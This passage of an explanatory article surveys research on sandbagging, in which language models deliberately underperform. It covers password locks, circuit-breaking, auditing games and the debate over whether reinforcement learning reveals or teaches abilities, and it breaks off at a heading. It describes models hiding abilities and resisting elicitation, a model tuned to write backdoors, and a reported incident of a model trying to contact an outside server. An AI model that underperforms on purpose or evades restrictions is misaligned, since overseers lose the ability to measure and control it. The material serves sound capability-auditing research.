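More detailed scores were less helpful than a pass-or-fail reward. For code, when the researchers instead used GPT-3.5's rating of how correct each program looked, the model learned a little faster at first but eventually got worse, because the programs with the highest ratings did not always work.

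The training took little computing power. Greenblatt and colleagues report that a supervised run took about an hour on one high-end graphics processor, and a reinforcement learning run about three. They struggled to get proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning method, to work, and they warn that more complex behaviours may need the expertise of a leading AI company. A run may therefore fail because of the trainer's lack of skill as well as the model's.

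### Why natural cases may be harder

All the locks described so far were added by fine-tuning a finished model. Other research had suggested that fine-tuning often makes only superficial changes, which later training can easily undo. If so, these models might be unusually easy to unlock.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with models of 18 million parameters, small enough to train from scratch. The task was to apply a sequence of simple functions to four digits. A model showing the strong behaviour applied all 32 functions correctly, while one showing the weak behaviour left the digits unchanged for 16 of them. Some models learned the task first and the lock afterward, and others learned both together.

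The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to reach the same level, but fine-tuning eventually unlocked them. Among the models locked afterward, those locked with more data were harder to unlock. So the difficulty depends partly on how thoroughly the lock was trained. Small models on an artificial task give only a rough idea of how much difference this would make in a large model.

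Greenblatt and colleagues give three further reasons why a naturally hidden capability might be harder to recover:

- A password lock may rest on a simple rule, while a natural obstacle could depend on the context in much more complicated ways.
- The weak model had learned to imitate the strong one, so it sometimes succeeded and gave the rewards something to reinforce. A natural model might never succeed.
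- The locked model had trained directly on strong answers. Even without the password, those answers may have been closer to the surface than a natural model's best work would be.

The third reason makes the results more relevant to an ability that someone has deliberately hidden than to one the model was never trained in. Gan's case looks more like an untrained ability, because there is no sign that anyone had trained Qwen3-32B to write good backdoors and then hidden the skill. The fact that one example unlocked the DeepSeek coder is therefore a poor guide to how much training Gan's model should have needed.

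*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that deliberately underperform because of goals that emerged in training or reasoning in the moment. Greenblatt and colleagues also did not model a developer who tries to make fine-tuning fail.

### The Elicitation Game and harder locks

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning on two kinds of model. The first had an ordinary password lock. The second had a harder lock that added circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activations whenever the password is missing.

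*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) summarises the results. Prompting and fine-tuning both brought out hidden answers to multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on code generation. Steering, which adds a direction to the activations, failed, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning. The coding result is closest to Gan's remark, because the ability was known to exist and fine-tuning brought it out when prompting did not.

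Le and colleagues then showed that a different kind of steering can work. For a set of questions, they recorded a model's activations when it was answering honestly and when it was underperforming, and took the direction v that separated the two. Instead of adding a fixed amount along v, they replaced each activation h with

h − (h·v)v + tv

Here h·v is how far the activation already lies along v, and t is the typical value of h·v when the model answers honestly. The method, called reference-grafting, does not change the model's weights.

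In one password-locked model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the value along v was −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked. As the researchers raised it from the first to the second, accuracy stayed low, rose steeply around 61% of the way, and then levelled off. Setting the value to zero, about 29% of the way, usually wasn't enough to unlock this model. The lock behaved more like a switch than a gradual loss of skill, which supports Greenblatt and colleagues' suspicion that a password lock is a simple rule.

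Unlike fine-tuning, grafting requires a sample of the model's answers when it is not hiding the capability. In most of these experiments, that sample came from prompts with the password. When Le and colleagues did not use the password at all, they recovered only about 28% of the hidden performance on questions about dangerous knowledge. Fine-tuning remains the more practical method for a tester who has no such sample.

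### Retests on larger models

Le and colleagues compared their method with fine-tuning on 11 password-locked models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. They measured success as the share of the gap recovered:

(accuracy after fine-tuning − accuracy when locked) / (accuracy with the password − accuracy when locked)

Fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap. A value above 100% means the tuned model did slightly better than it had with the password. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, the lock had lowered accuracy by 98 percentage points, and fine-tuning recovered all of it. Adding random noise to the weights, another proposed method, recovered at most 3% of the gap in any model.

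This is good evidence that the 2024 result holds for larger models, but it comes from multiple-choice questions in grade-school science. Le and colleagues also trained the locks on only 160 to 240 questions, and locks trained on more questions may be harder to undo.

Circuit-breaking made the hidden capability much harder to recover. No method Le and colleagues tried on their own circuit-broken model, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the gap. The model still had the capability, since it scored almost as well as the original when given the password. Removing the circuit-breaking weights brought back the ordinary lock. A tester who relied on fine-tuning would have wrongly concluded that the model had little hidden capability.

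*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite pattern. The study used the Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, in a base version and an "instruct" version trained to follow instructions. The table shows the percentage of questions the models answered correctly with each method.

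| Method | Base, password lock | Instruct, password lock | Base, circuit-broken | Instruct, circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the first words of the answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Niyigaba and colleagues' own method | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

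On the ordinary password locks, five examples in a prompt worked far better than fine-tuning on examples. On the circuit-broken base model, full fine-tuning did more than twice as well as the five-example prompt, although supplying the first words of the answer worked slightly better than fine-tuning. The paper's own method works on attention heads, small components that pass information between tokens. It groups heads whose outputs vary together across questions when the model answers honestly. From each group, it picks the heads that lose the most links to the rest of the group when the model underperforms, and trains only a few new parameters on those heads.

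Fine-tuning may have done poorly because the researchers used too few examples. Niyigaba and colleagues say they drew their examples from 400 general-knowledge questions, and in other experiments they used as few as four or 16. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred examples to unlock a multiple-choice model. If the locked Mistral models also got only a handful, we should expect weak recovery, given Greenblatt and colleagues' result. Le and colleagues' grafting recovered 94% and 99% of the gap in the password-locked versions of these Mistral models, so the models did still have the ability.

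How well a method seems to work also depends on how researchers score the answers. Le and colleagues tested grafting on the circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*. Grafting appeared to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. But the model's text was often incoherent, and the figure fell to 35% when they counted only coherent answers. A model that can pick the right letter may still be unable to write a working program, so multiple-choice results probably overstate what some methods would achieve on code.

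Niyigaba and colleagues also tested larger models with no lock. They told these models in the prompt to underperform, then tried to recover their accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

| Model | Told to underperform | Five worked examples | Fine-tuning with LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 51.3% | 60.1% | 62.4% |
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 15.6% | 64.9% | 68.1% |
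| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 73.0% | 57.1% | 63.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 20.0% | 74.5% | – |

Fine-tuning did much better than worked examples in a prompt on three of the four models. On Qwen3-32B, the model Gan used, five worked examples did better than either kind of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning of that model was also unreliable, with a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points across five runs. A tester who ran it only once could easily have missed most of the ability, so it makes sense to repeat the training several times, also try good prompts, and take the best score.

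## Using training to test whether a model is holding back

In the experiments with password-locked models, the researchers knew that each model had a hidden ability, but an auditor testing an unfamiliar model doesn't know whether it has one. If the model scores badly on a dangerous task, it may be weak or holding back. Fine-tuning seems to offer a way to tell, because a model that was holding back should improve sharply.

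The UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic tested this idea in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025). Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of every underperforming model. But auditors who used the method misjudged three of the five models, partly because training also improved some honest models.

### Five models and two teams

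One team prepared five models and chose the tests. A second team of three or four auditors had to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tests. A referee enforced the rules and judged the auditors' evidence.

Two of the models, code-named Cedar and Oak, were password-locked. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were honest, meaning nobody had trained them to hold back. To count as underperforming, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password on at least one test. No test can prove that a model has nothing hidden, so the rules required the honest models to score no more than five points below the models they came from.

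The tests covered general reasoning, writing code, advanced science questions, tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, and hacking puzzles in which the model uses a command line to find hidden text. The auditors were allowed to compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model they knew to be honest. They were not allowed to compare the five models with one another, because a real auditor often has only one unfamiliar model to examine.

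To win, the auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each underperforming model was holding back and at most 50% confident that each honest model was. They also had to present evidence that the referee could follow.

### What training access changed

The auditors first had 160 person-hours without training access. They read the models' answers, tried 16 alternative sets of instructions, and used probes to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activations. The probes pointed to Cedar, but the auditors didn't trust them enough and relied mainly on prompting, which raised the scores of honest models about as much as those of underperforming ones. Even instructions unrelated to the task sometimes raised an honest model's score.

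The auditors then had another 80 person-hours with the same five models, and this time they were allowed to train them. Nobody had told the auditors how well they had done before. The table shows how confident they were that each model was holding back.

| Model | Actual behaviour | Without training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Held back on several tests | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
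| Oak | Held back on hacking puzzles only | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Honest | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Yew | Honest | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The auditors judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would give two or three correct verdicts on average. In the first phase, the auditors wrongly called Cedar "the only model that should be deployed". Training access then led them to correct their verdicts on Cedar and Maple, but also to drop a correct verdict on Oak.

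That first verdict on Oak was partly luck. The auditors were 75% confident that Oak was holding back on the hacking puzzles, which was correct, but they were 92% confident that it was also holding back on the reasoning test, which it wasn't. The percentages should also be read with some caution, since the rules rewarded confidence above 90% or below 50%. The two scores of 49% probably reflect doubt more than a firm belief that the models were honest.

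Expectations can mislead an auditor, as they did with Yew. It performed about as well as Llama-3.1-8B, the model the auditors already trusted. But they expected an unfamiliar model to be more capable, so they treated ordinary mistakes, such as repeating a command that had already failed, as suspicious.

Lack of time explains some of the errors. The auditors didn't manage to train any model on a demonstration of the hacking puzzles or tic-tac-toe, and they didn't train Yew at all. The researchers ran the missing experiments after the game and concluded that the auditors would probably have caught Oak and cleared Yew, making four of the five verdicts correct. But the researchers already knew the answers, so this is weaker evidence than a correct verdict during the game.

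The game was too small to provide an error rate for audits of this kind. It had one team of auditors and only ten models, including those in an easier practice round. In the practice round, the auditors caught one of two underperforming models and wrongly flagged none of the three honest ones. Their performance evidently depended heavily on which models they judged.

### One correct demonstration

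To train a model for a test, the auditors looked for a question that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 consistently solved and the model consistently got wrong. They fine-tuned the model on one of Claude's correct answers, repeated up to 64 times, then kept its best score from several points during training.

The rules let the auditors use up to 16 demonstrations. They used one because they expected a larger set to improve honest models more, which would make them harder to distinguish from models that were holding back.

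The table gives some of the scores before and after this training, including those from the experiments after the game.

| Model and test | Before | After one demonstration | Holding back on this test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning | 75% | 92% | Yes |
| Cedar, hacking puzzles | 31% | 59% | Yes |
| Oak, hacking puzzles | 28% | 64% | Yes |
| Baobab, science questions | 55% | 65% | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 61% | 71% | No |
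| Maple, tic-tac-toe | 5% | 59% | No |
| Baobab, tic-tac-toe | 28% | 98% | No |

Cedar and Oak scored higher after training than they had with their passwords on every test where they had been holding back. With the password, Cedar scored 90% on reasoning and 58% on the hacking puzzles, and Oak scored 41% on the hacking puzzles. One demonstration per test would have been enough for a tester to learn the most these models could do.

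The honest models improved too, and one of them had the largest gain in the table. Tic-tac-toe is a special case because the opponent always responds to the same moves in the same way. A model can succeed every time by repeating the demonstrated moves, without getting better at the game in general. Baobab's 10-point gain on science questions has no such simple explanation, which is why the auditors still believed that Baobab was holding back.

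The size of a gain is also a poor measure of how much a model was hiding. Oak gained 36 points on the hacking puzzles after training, but its password had raised its score by only 13. Llama-3.3-70B, from which the researchers built Oak, scored 56% on the same puzzles and 63% after training on one demonstration, which is about the level Oak reached after training. An auditor who attributed all 36 points to deliberate underperformance would have considerably overestimated how much Oak was holding back.

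Keeping the best of several scores also inflates the gains a little. Scores vary by chance from one test to the next, so the highest will tend to exceed the model's typical score even if training has changed nothing. This happens whether or not the model is holding back, and it makes small gains particularly hard to interpret.

Cedar and Oak both came from Llama-3.3-70B, so the game doesn't show whether one demonstration would work as well on other model families. A model that underperforms of its own accord might be harder to unlock, but Taylor and Bloom point out in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* that it would probably have to reason about when and how to underperform. An auditor might be able to read that reasoning.

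### Why removing underperformance is easier than detecting it

Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model that scores above 65% on a test of a dangerous skill. The developer has four models, and one demonstration brings each to its full ability. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Before training | After training | Gain in points | Holding back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 70% | 25 | Yes |
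| B | 60% | 68% | 8 | Yes |
| C | 52% | 64% | 12 | No |
| D | 66% | 67% | 1 | No |

Before training, only D is above the limit, so the developer would not apply the safeguards to A and B. After training, A, B and D are above it and C is still below. The developer can now make the right decision about every model without knowing which had been holding back.

The developer would have to judge from the gains which models had been holding back, and no cut-off sorts them correctly. A cut-off of five points catches A and B but wrongly flags C. A cut-off of 15 clears C but misses B, and a cut-off of 10 misses B and still flags C.

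To remove underperformance, training only has to bring every model up to its real ability. If an honest model improves too, the developer gets a better estimate of its ability as well. To detect underperformance, the developer also has to know how much an honest model would have improved. A trusted model can't reliably show this for an unfamiliar one, because the honest models in the game improved by widely varying amounts. On the reasoning test, Llama-3.1-8B gained 10 points from one demonstration, while Baobab and Maple gained nothing because they already scored above 90% and had little room to improve.

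Honest models may improve with training because they start below their full ability. A model might have the scientific knowledge for a question but lay out its reasoning badly, or be able to solve a puzzle but use the tools clumsily. The researchers think the auditors would have done better if every honest model had reached its full ability on every test before the game. But they note that a real auditor would face the same difficulty, because ordinary models also perform below their full ability.

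These results are relevant to Gan's remark about training and prompting. Nobody had hidden anything in Baobab or Llama-3.1-8B, but their scores before training understated what they could do after a little fine-tuning. A jump in performance after fine-tuning is good evidence that the earlier score underestimated the tuned model's ability, but much weaker evidence that the model was concealing anything.

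*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* recommends that developers look into training models on the tested task as a routine precaution, not only when they suspect a model of holding back. Detection would still be useful because, as the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues, a model found to be underperforming might be deceptive in other ways too. A developer who only trained away the underperformance on one test would get no warning of that.

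### Why the demonstration has to come from the right task

Testers may not have a correct demonstration of the task they are worried about, so the auditors also tried demonstrations from other tests. This worked well on Cedar, which gained 17 points on the hacking puzzles and 41 points on tic-tac-toe after training on one science question.

Oak held back only on the hacking puzzles, and training it on demonstrations from other tests barely changed that. Training on a reasoning question raised Oak's reasoning score by seven points but did not change its score on the hacking puzzles. The auditors abandoned their correct verdict because they saw no improvement on the puzzles after training on reasoning or code.

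This is compatible with the 2024 experiments on password-locked models, where unlocking one subject often unlocked others, because the training examples in those experiments came from subjects on which the model was already holding back. Greenblatt and colleagues left one subject out of the locking, but the model held back on it too. To fit a correct example from any of these subjects, training had to reduce the model's tendency to give weak answers, and that change carried over to other subjects.

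Oak had no such habit on reasoning questions, so training it on correct answers could make it slightly better at reasoning without changing what it did on the hacking puzzles. Taylor and Bloom, who both worked on the game, describe the same pattern. Training a model on a task where it was underperforming often restored its performance on other tasks, while training it on a task where it wasn't underperforming generally did not.

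This explanation fits both sets of results, although neither study tested it directly and Oak is only one model. It suggests that a tester worried about a model's hacking skill needs to see the model hack. Good results on easier or safer tasks aren't enough, because the tester doesn't know which tasks the model is holding back on.

If training a model on one kind of task raises its score on another, that does not prove the model was holding back. When the auditors trained the honest Llama-3.1-8B on one coding problem, its reasoning score rose by about 10 points, as much as it had after training on a reasoning question.

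The auditors also tried training unrelated to the tests. They fine-tuned the models on about 4,000 examples of complying with harmful requests, in case a general reluctance to help was keeping the scores down. Refusals fell almost to zero, but no model's test performance improved, and on most tests it got significantly worse. Earlier studies had restored performance by fine-tuning, often with examples much closer to the tests.

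### Abilities that never appear during reinforcement learning

Every test in the game had clear right answers, so correct demonstrations were easy to find. For open-ended work such as research, they may be impossible to produce. Training a reasoning model on a different model's answers could also disrupt the way it reasons. In such cases, testers can try reinforcement learning instead, if they can judge the results reliably.

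Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model produces during training. Suppose a question has possible answers y, each with a probability p(y) and a reward R(y). In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the average update to the weights is in the direction

Σ p(y) R(y) ∇log p(y)

The sum runs over all possible answers, and ∇log p(y) is the change in the weights that most increases the probability of answer y. Each good answer's influence on the training is multiplied by the probability that the model gives it, so a correct answer that the model almost never gives has almost no influence.

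Supervised fine-tuning on a correct answer y* follows ∇log p(y*), which is not multiplied by the model's probability of writing y*. The tester supplies the answer, so it has its full effect even if the model would never have written it. One demonstration can therefore succeed where thousands of scored attempts fail.

If a training run produces no correct answers, the rewards stay flat, just as they would if the model lacked the ability. Sampling more answers can help only if the ability appears by chance, even if rarely.

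In reinforcement learning, "exploration" refers to the variety of answers a model tries, and "exploration hacking" means deliberately limiting that variety to influence the result. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned to hold back could resist reinforcement learning intended to bring out their abilities, but that supervised fine-tuning on example answers quickly restored their performance.

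A failed reinforcement learning run isn't strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. The evidence is stronger if supervised fine-tuning on good answers to the same task has also failed. Even a successful run shows only what the model can do on the tasks used in training, since a model like Oak could do its best on those and still hold back on others.

### When good examples and reliable scores are both missing

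Testing is hardest when a task has no good demonstrations and no reliable way to score the answers. Testers might then have to rely on weak supervision, meaning examples or scores from a source less capable than the model. Greenblatt and colleagues found that examples from a weaker model recovered only part of a hidden ability. A later study, *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, addresses this problem.

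Other researchers are trying to find the mechanism inside a model that makes it underperform. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) proposes an account of this mechanism, based on models that researchers built to underperform. Auditors could use this account to design interventions that bring out a withheld ability. According to the paper, someone could also use it to train models that resist those interventions, but publishing the work does more good than harm.

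Most of these methods need more access than a plain API gives, and the AI Security Institute notes that outside testers often don't have that access. In the auditing game, testers without it could only have read answers and tried prompts, the methods that led the auditors to recommend Cedar.

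## Whether training revealed the ability or taught it

Gan told WIRED that fine-tuning had brought out capabilities an API would not have revealed. He also said that reinforcement learning suits specialised tasks that existing models cannot do. He was describing training as revealing an ability the model already had in the first remark, and as teaching a new one in the second. Both could be true of the same project, since a model might know what a backdoor looks like but still have to learn how to fit one into a large program.

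The untuned model's low score was accurate if training taught the ability, but misleading if training only revealed it. In that second case, someone with a better prompt or more patience might have got the same result without training.

To tell whether training revealed the ability or taught it, researchers can look at how much training the model needed, whether the untuned model succeeds when they sample it many times, whether a weaker model gains as much from the same training, and whether the skill extends to tasks outside the training data. Each kind of evidence can mislead, so it is best to collect several.

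### How little training was enough

When a single example restores a broad skill such as programming, the model almost certainly had the skill already, because it couldn't learn to program from one example. The one-demonstration recoveries in password-locked models are therefore convincing evidence that training revealed the ability. The argument is weaker for narrow behaviour. Ten examples were enough for Paxton-Fear's model to write one kind of vulnerability, but a model could learn a single flawed pattern from ten examples.

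In reinforcement learning, we can calculate a limit on how much the scores themselves could teach. If an answer passes with probability p, a pass-or-fail score carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. At a 1% success rate, that is about 0.08 bits, so 10,000 scores carry roughly 800 bits, as much as 100 characters of plain text. At a 50% success rate, each score carries one bit and 10,000 scores equal about 1,250 characters. Nobody could explain software security in so little space, so most of the knowledge behind a successful run must come from the model's earlier training.

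Training may still have taught the ability. A model can combine things it knows into a method it has never used, and it may find the combination by practicing and receiving scores. Programs that learned Go by reinforcement learning discovered new strategies this way, though they played a very large number of games.

A long training run is not good evidence that the training taught the model an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues used 32,000 scored answers to bring back abilities they knew their locked models already had.

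### Sampling the original model many times

A more direct test is to give the untuned model many attempts and measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.01, this is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. An API user who makes many queries could therefore find an ability they would probably miss with one. They would have to recognise the successful answer among the failures, which is easy if a program can check it and hard if the answer is a subtle flaw in a long piece of code.

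Researchers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from a larger set of answers. Suppose they sample n answers and c of them are correct. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, use the standard estimator:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of selections that contain no correct answer. With two correct answers out of 64, pass@8 is 23.6%. Putting 2/64 into the simpler formula gives 22.4%, because that formula's estimates are slightly too low on average.

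If the untuned model succeeds in any of its samples, that is strong evidence that training did not create the ability from nothing. Failures are weaker evidence that the ability was absent, because if all n samples fail, we can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/n. That upper limit is 4.6% after 64 failures and 1.2% after 256.

Sampling also has no natural stopping point. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that even picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct answer, given an astronomically large number of attempts. If ability meant succeeding within unlimited attempts, almost any model would have almost any skill. A model should therefore be judged on whether it succeeds within a feasible number of attempts. Yue and colleagues used up to 1,024.

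The boundary is even less clear for tasks with several steps. Suppose that writing a working backdoor takes five steps and the untuned model gets each one right 20% of the time. It then completes all five 0.032% of the time (0.2⁵), so a tester would need more than 9,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one success. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model completes the task 59% of the time. This would look to the tester like a new ability, although the model could already do each step some of the time. This is probably the most useful way to think about Gan's case, because the two remarks then describe the same change at different scales.

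Anyone with Gan's training set-up could run the test on his model. They would write a few good prompts that openly ask the untuned Qwen3-32B for backdoors, collect several hundred answers per task, and score them with the reward used in training.

### Weaker models and unfamiliar tasks

Giving the same training to a weaker model helps show where the skill came from. If the weaker model ends up just as good, the training data probably supplied most of the skill. If only the stronger model improves, the training probably drew on something that only the stronger model had. But the stronger model may instead have learned faster from the same data, and this comparison can't rule that out.

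In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters stayed well ahead of their untuned versions after reinforcement learning as the number of attempts at each problem rose to 16. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gap narrowed. The paper interprets this as evidence that the larger models learned new ways of reasoning while the small one only became more consistent. Sixteen attempts are too few to support that interpretation, because an untuned model that solves a problem 2% of the time would fail all 16 attempts about 72% of the time and could easily seem unable to solve it.

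Researchers can also test the tuned model on tasks that the training left out. EleutherAI's tuned models found about 35% of exploits of types that were not in their training data. The examples can't have taught the details of those exploits, though they may have taught a general habit of looking for exploits. Failure to transfer is even harder to interpret, because the model may still have the skill. Training on reasoning questions, for example, did not bring out Oak's hidden skill at hacking puzzles.

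### The case that reinforcement learning only reveals

The largest body of evidence on this question concerns reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Many researchers believed this training gave the models new ways to reason.

Yue and colleagues tested that belief by comparing models before and after such training. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, most of them trained with GRPO. For code, they used a 7-billion-parameter model trained for 832 steps on 12,000 programming problems, and a 14-billion-parameter model called DeepCoder. They gave the untuned models no worked examples, so the prompts could not supply any of the reasoning.

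The trained models did better than the untuned models on a single attempt, but the untuned models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematical problems, the untuned 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than the trained one when each had 128 attempts per problem. In one training run, the share of problems solved on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

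An invented example with two problems shows how both things can happen at once.

| Model | Solves problem A | Solves problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 30% of the time | 2% of the time | 16% | 99.7% |
| Trained | 90% of the time | Never | 45% | 50% |

Training made the model much more reliable on problem A but stopped it from using the approach that occasionally solved problem B. A user would prefer the trained model when asking only once, but the untuned one when able to ask 256 times and check every answer.

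A model can also get a maths problem right by luck, which would inflate pass@k for the untuned models. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The untuned model answered 25 of these hardest problems correctly at least once, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer had sound reasoning. For the trained model, the figure was 23 out of 25. Guessing matters much less with code, because a program has almost no chance of passing a full set of unit tests by luck.

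Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the untuned models were to produce the trained models' answers. They concluded that the untuned models could already produce this reasoning, and that training had made it more common. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did extend what a model could solve.

These results are good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics and short programs mostly makes existing successes more frequent. They don't rule out that it also teaches something new, because pass@k would still fall overall if a model learned to solve five new problems but its answers became too uniform to solve ten others. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, and suggest that longer training and tasks with many steps might give a different result.

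### Longer training and tasks with several steps

Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* (2025) that training can teach a model new abilities. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. To keep the model improving, they penalised it for moving away from a reference copy and periodically replaced that copy with a more recent version of the model. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model was weakest. Training did little to widen the range of problems it could solve in areas where it was already strong, and sometimes narrowed that range, as Yue and colleagues had found.

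The two results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Yue and colleagues mostly tested subjects in which the untuned models sometimes succeeded, while the clearest gains in *ProRL* were on unfamiliar puzzles, after much longer training. But a model that fails all of a few hundred attempts before training may still have a small chance of success.

To test tasks with several steps, Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching a small collection of paragraphs up to five times per attempt. Some questions needed two independent searches, while others needed a second search that depended on the first, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. They trained one copy of the model with reinforcement learning on 200 questions and another with supervised fine-tuning on expert solutions to the same questions. The table shows how many of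 100 test problems each version solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Type of problem | Untuned | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two linked searches | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On linked searches, the model trained by reinforcement learning did as well as the untuned model when each had few attempts per problem, and better when each had many. This is the reverse of the usual pattern in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught the model to do something it could not do before.

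The numbers are too small to support that firmly. On linked searches, the trained model solved five problems that the untuned model never solved, and failed one that the untuned model solved. If training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Adding the questions with separate searches brings the totals to ten gained and two lost, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time under the same assumption. A problem that the untuned model solves 1% of the time has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts, so the untuned model may already have been able to solve some of the problems counted as gains.

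Zhai and colleagues' explanation of the gain also makes it sound as if training revealed the ability. They found that training shifted the model toward the existing strategies that more often led to a correct answer. The model searched for much the same things as before but made better use of what it found. Yue and colleagues might describe this change as more efficient use of an existing ability.

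The supervised results also complicate the idea that training on examples teaches new abilities while training on scores only reveals existing ones. Fine-tuning on expert solutions reduced the number of linked-search questions the model could solve from 77 to 73, although Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's answers expanded what a model could do. The effect of examples evidently depends on the task and on whether the model can use them.

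### The state of the argument in 2026

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a February 2026 survey, calls the dispute unresolved and describes an emerging compromise. Under this view, reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at tasks it can already do, but may produce new behaviour on tasks at the edge of its competence.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that samples a model many times to find problems it almost never solves, then gives it a little guidance from a teacher on some of them so that reinforcement learning has successes to reward. This improved pass@256 more consistently than reinforcement learning alone. The training run both taught the model new ideas, through the teacher's guidance, and reinforced them, through rewards.

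Researchers also continue to report the original pattern. In *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The paper concludes that the trained model solved "essentially no problems" that the original model couldn't. The pass@64 figures match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the drop could be due to a single problem. The result agrees with Yue and colleagues but adds little evidence.

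None of these studies involved backdoors. Gan's project used reinforcement learning on difficult, specialised tasks, where the evidence that training creates new abilities is strongest but still limited. If his tasks were short and the untuned model sometimes succeeded, the results from mathematics suggest that an API user who tried enough times could have seen the ability too. But the five-step example shows that if the tasks needed many steps, the ability might have been practically impossible to see without training.

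### What a model can do and what it would do

Whether training revealed the ability or taught it, a tuned model that writes backdoors shows only that training can make the model write them. It doesn't show that the original model would write them for an ordinary user. That is a question of propensity, which needs a different test from capability.

Fine-tuning is a reasonable way to measure a model's capability, but it can change the model's propensity to use that capability. To measure propensity, a tester has to give the original model realistic requests and count how often the behaviour appears. A plain API is enough for this if the tester can afford enough requests and can recognise the behaviour in the answers.

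A dispute in October 2026 shows what happens when testers mix the two. According to The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server*, the Canadian AI company Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. The model tried to send a short placeholder text to a server in Beijing, but Cohere's restrictions blocked it. To investigate, Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command to complete. Some of the addresses it filled in belonged to Alibaba's servers in China.

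Critics replied that Cohere had steered the model toward the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurred unprompted. The criticism is fair for the second experiment, in which the model completed a command that someone had already started. The first attempt happened without such help, but a single incident doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs. Critics also suggested a harmless cause, that Alibaba had trained the model in environments that routinely saved files to Alibaba's cloud servers.

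### Qwen3-Coder and the American customer

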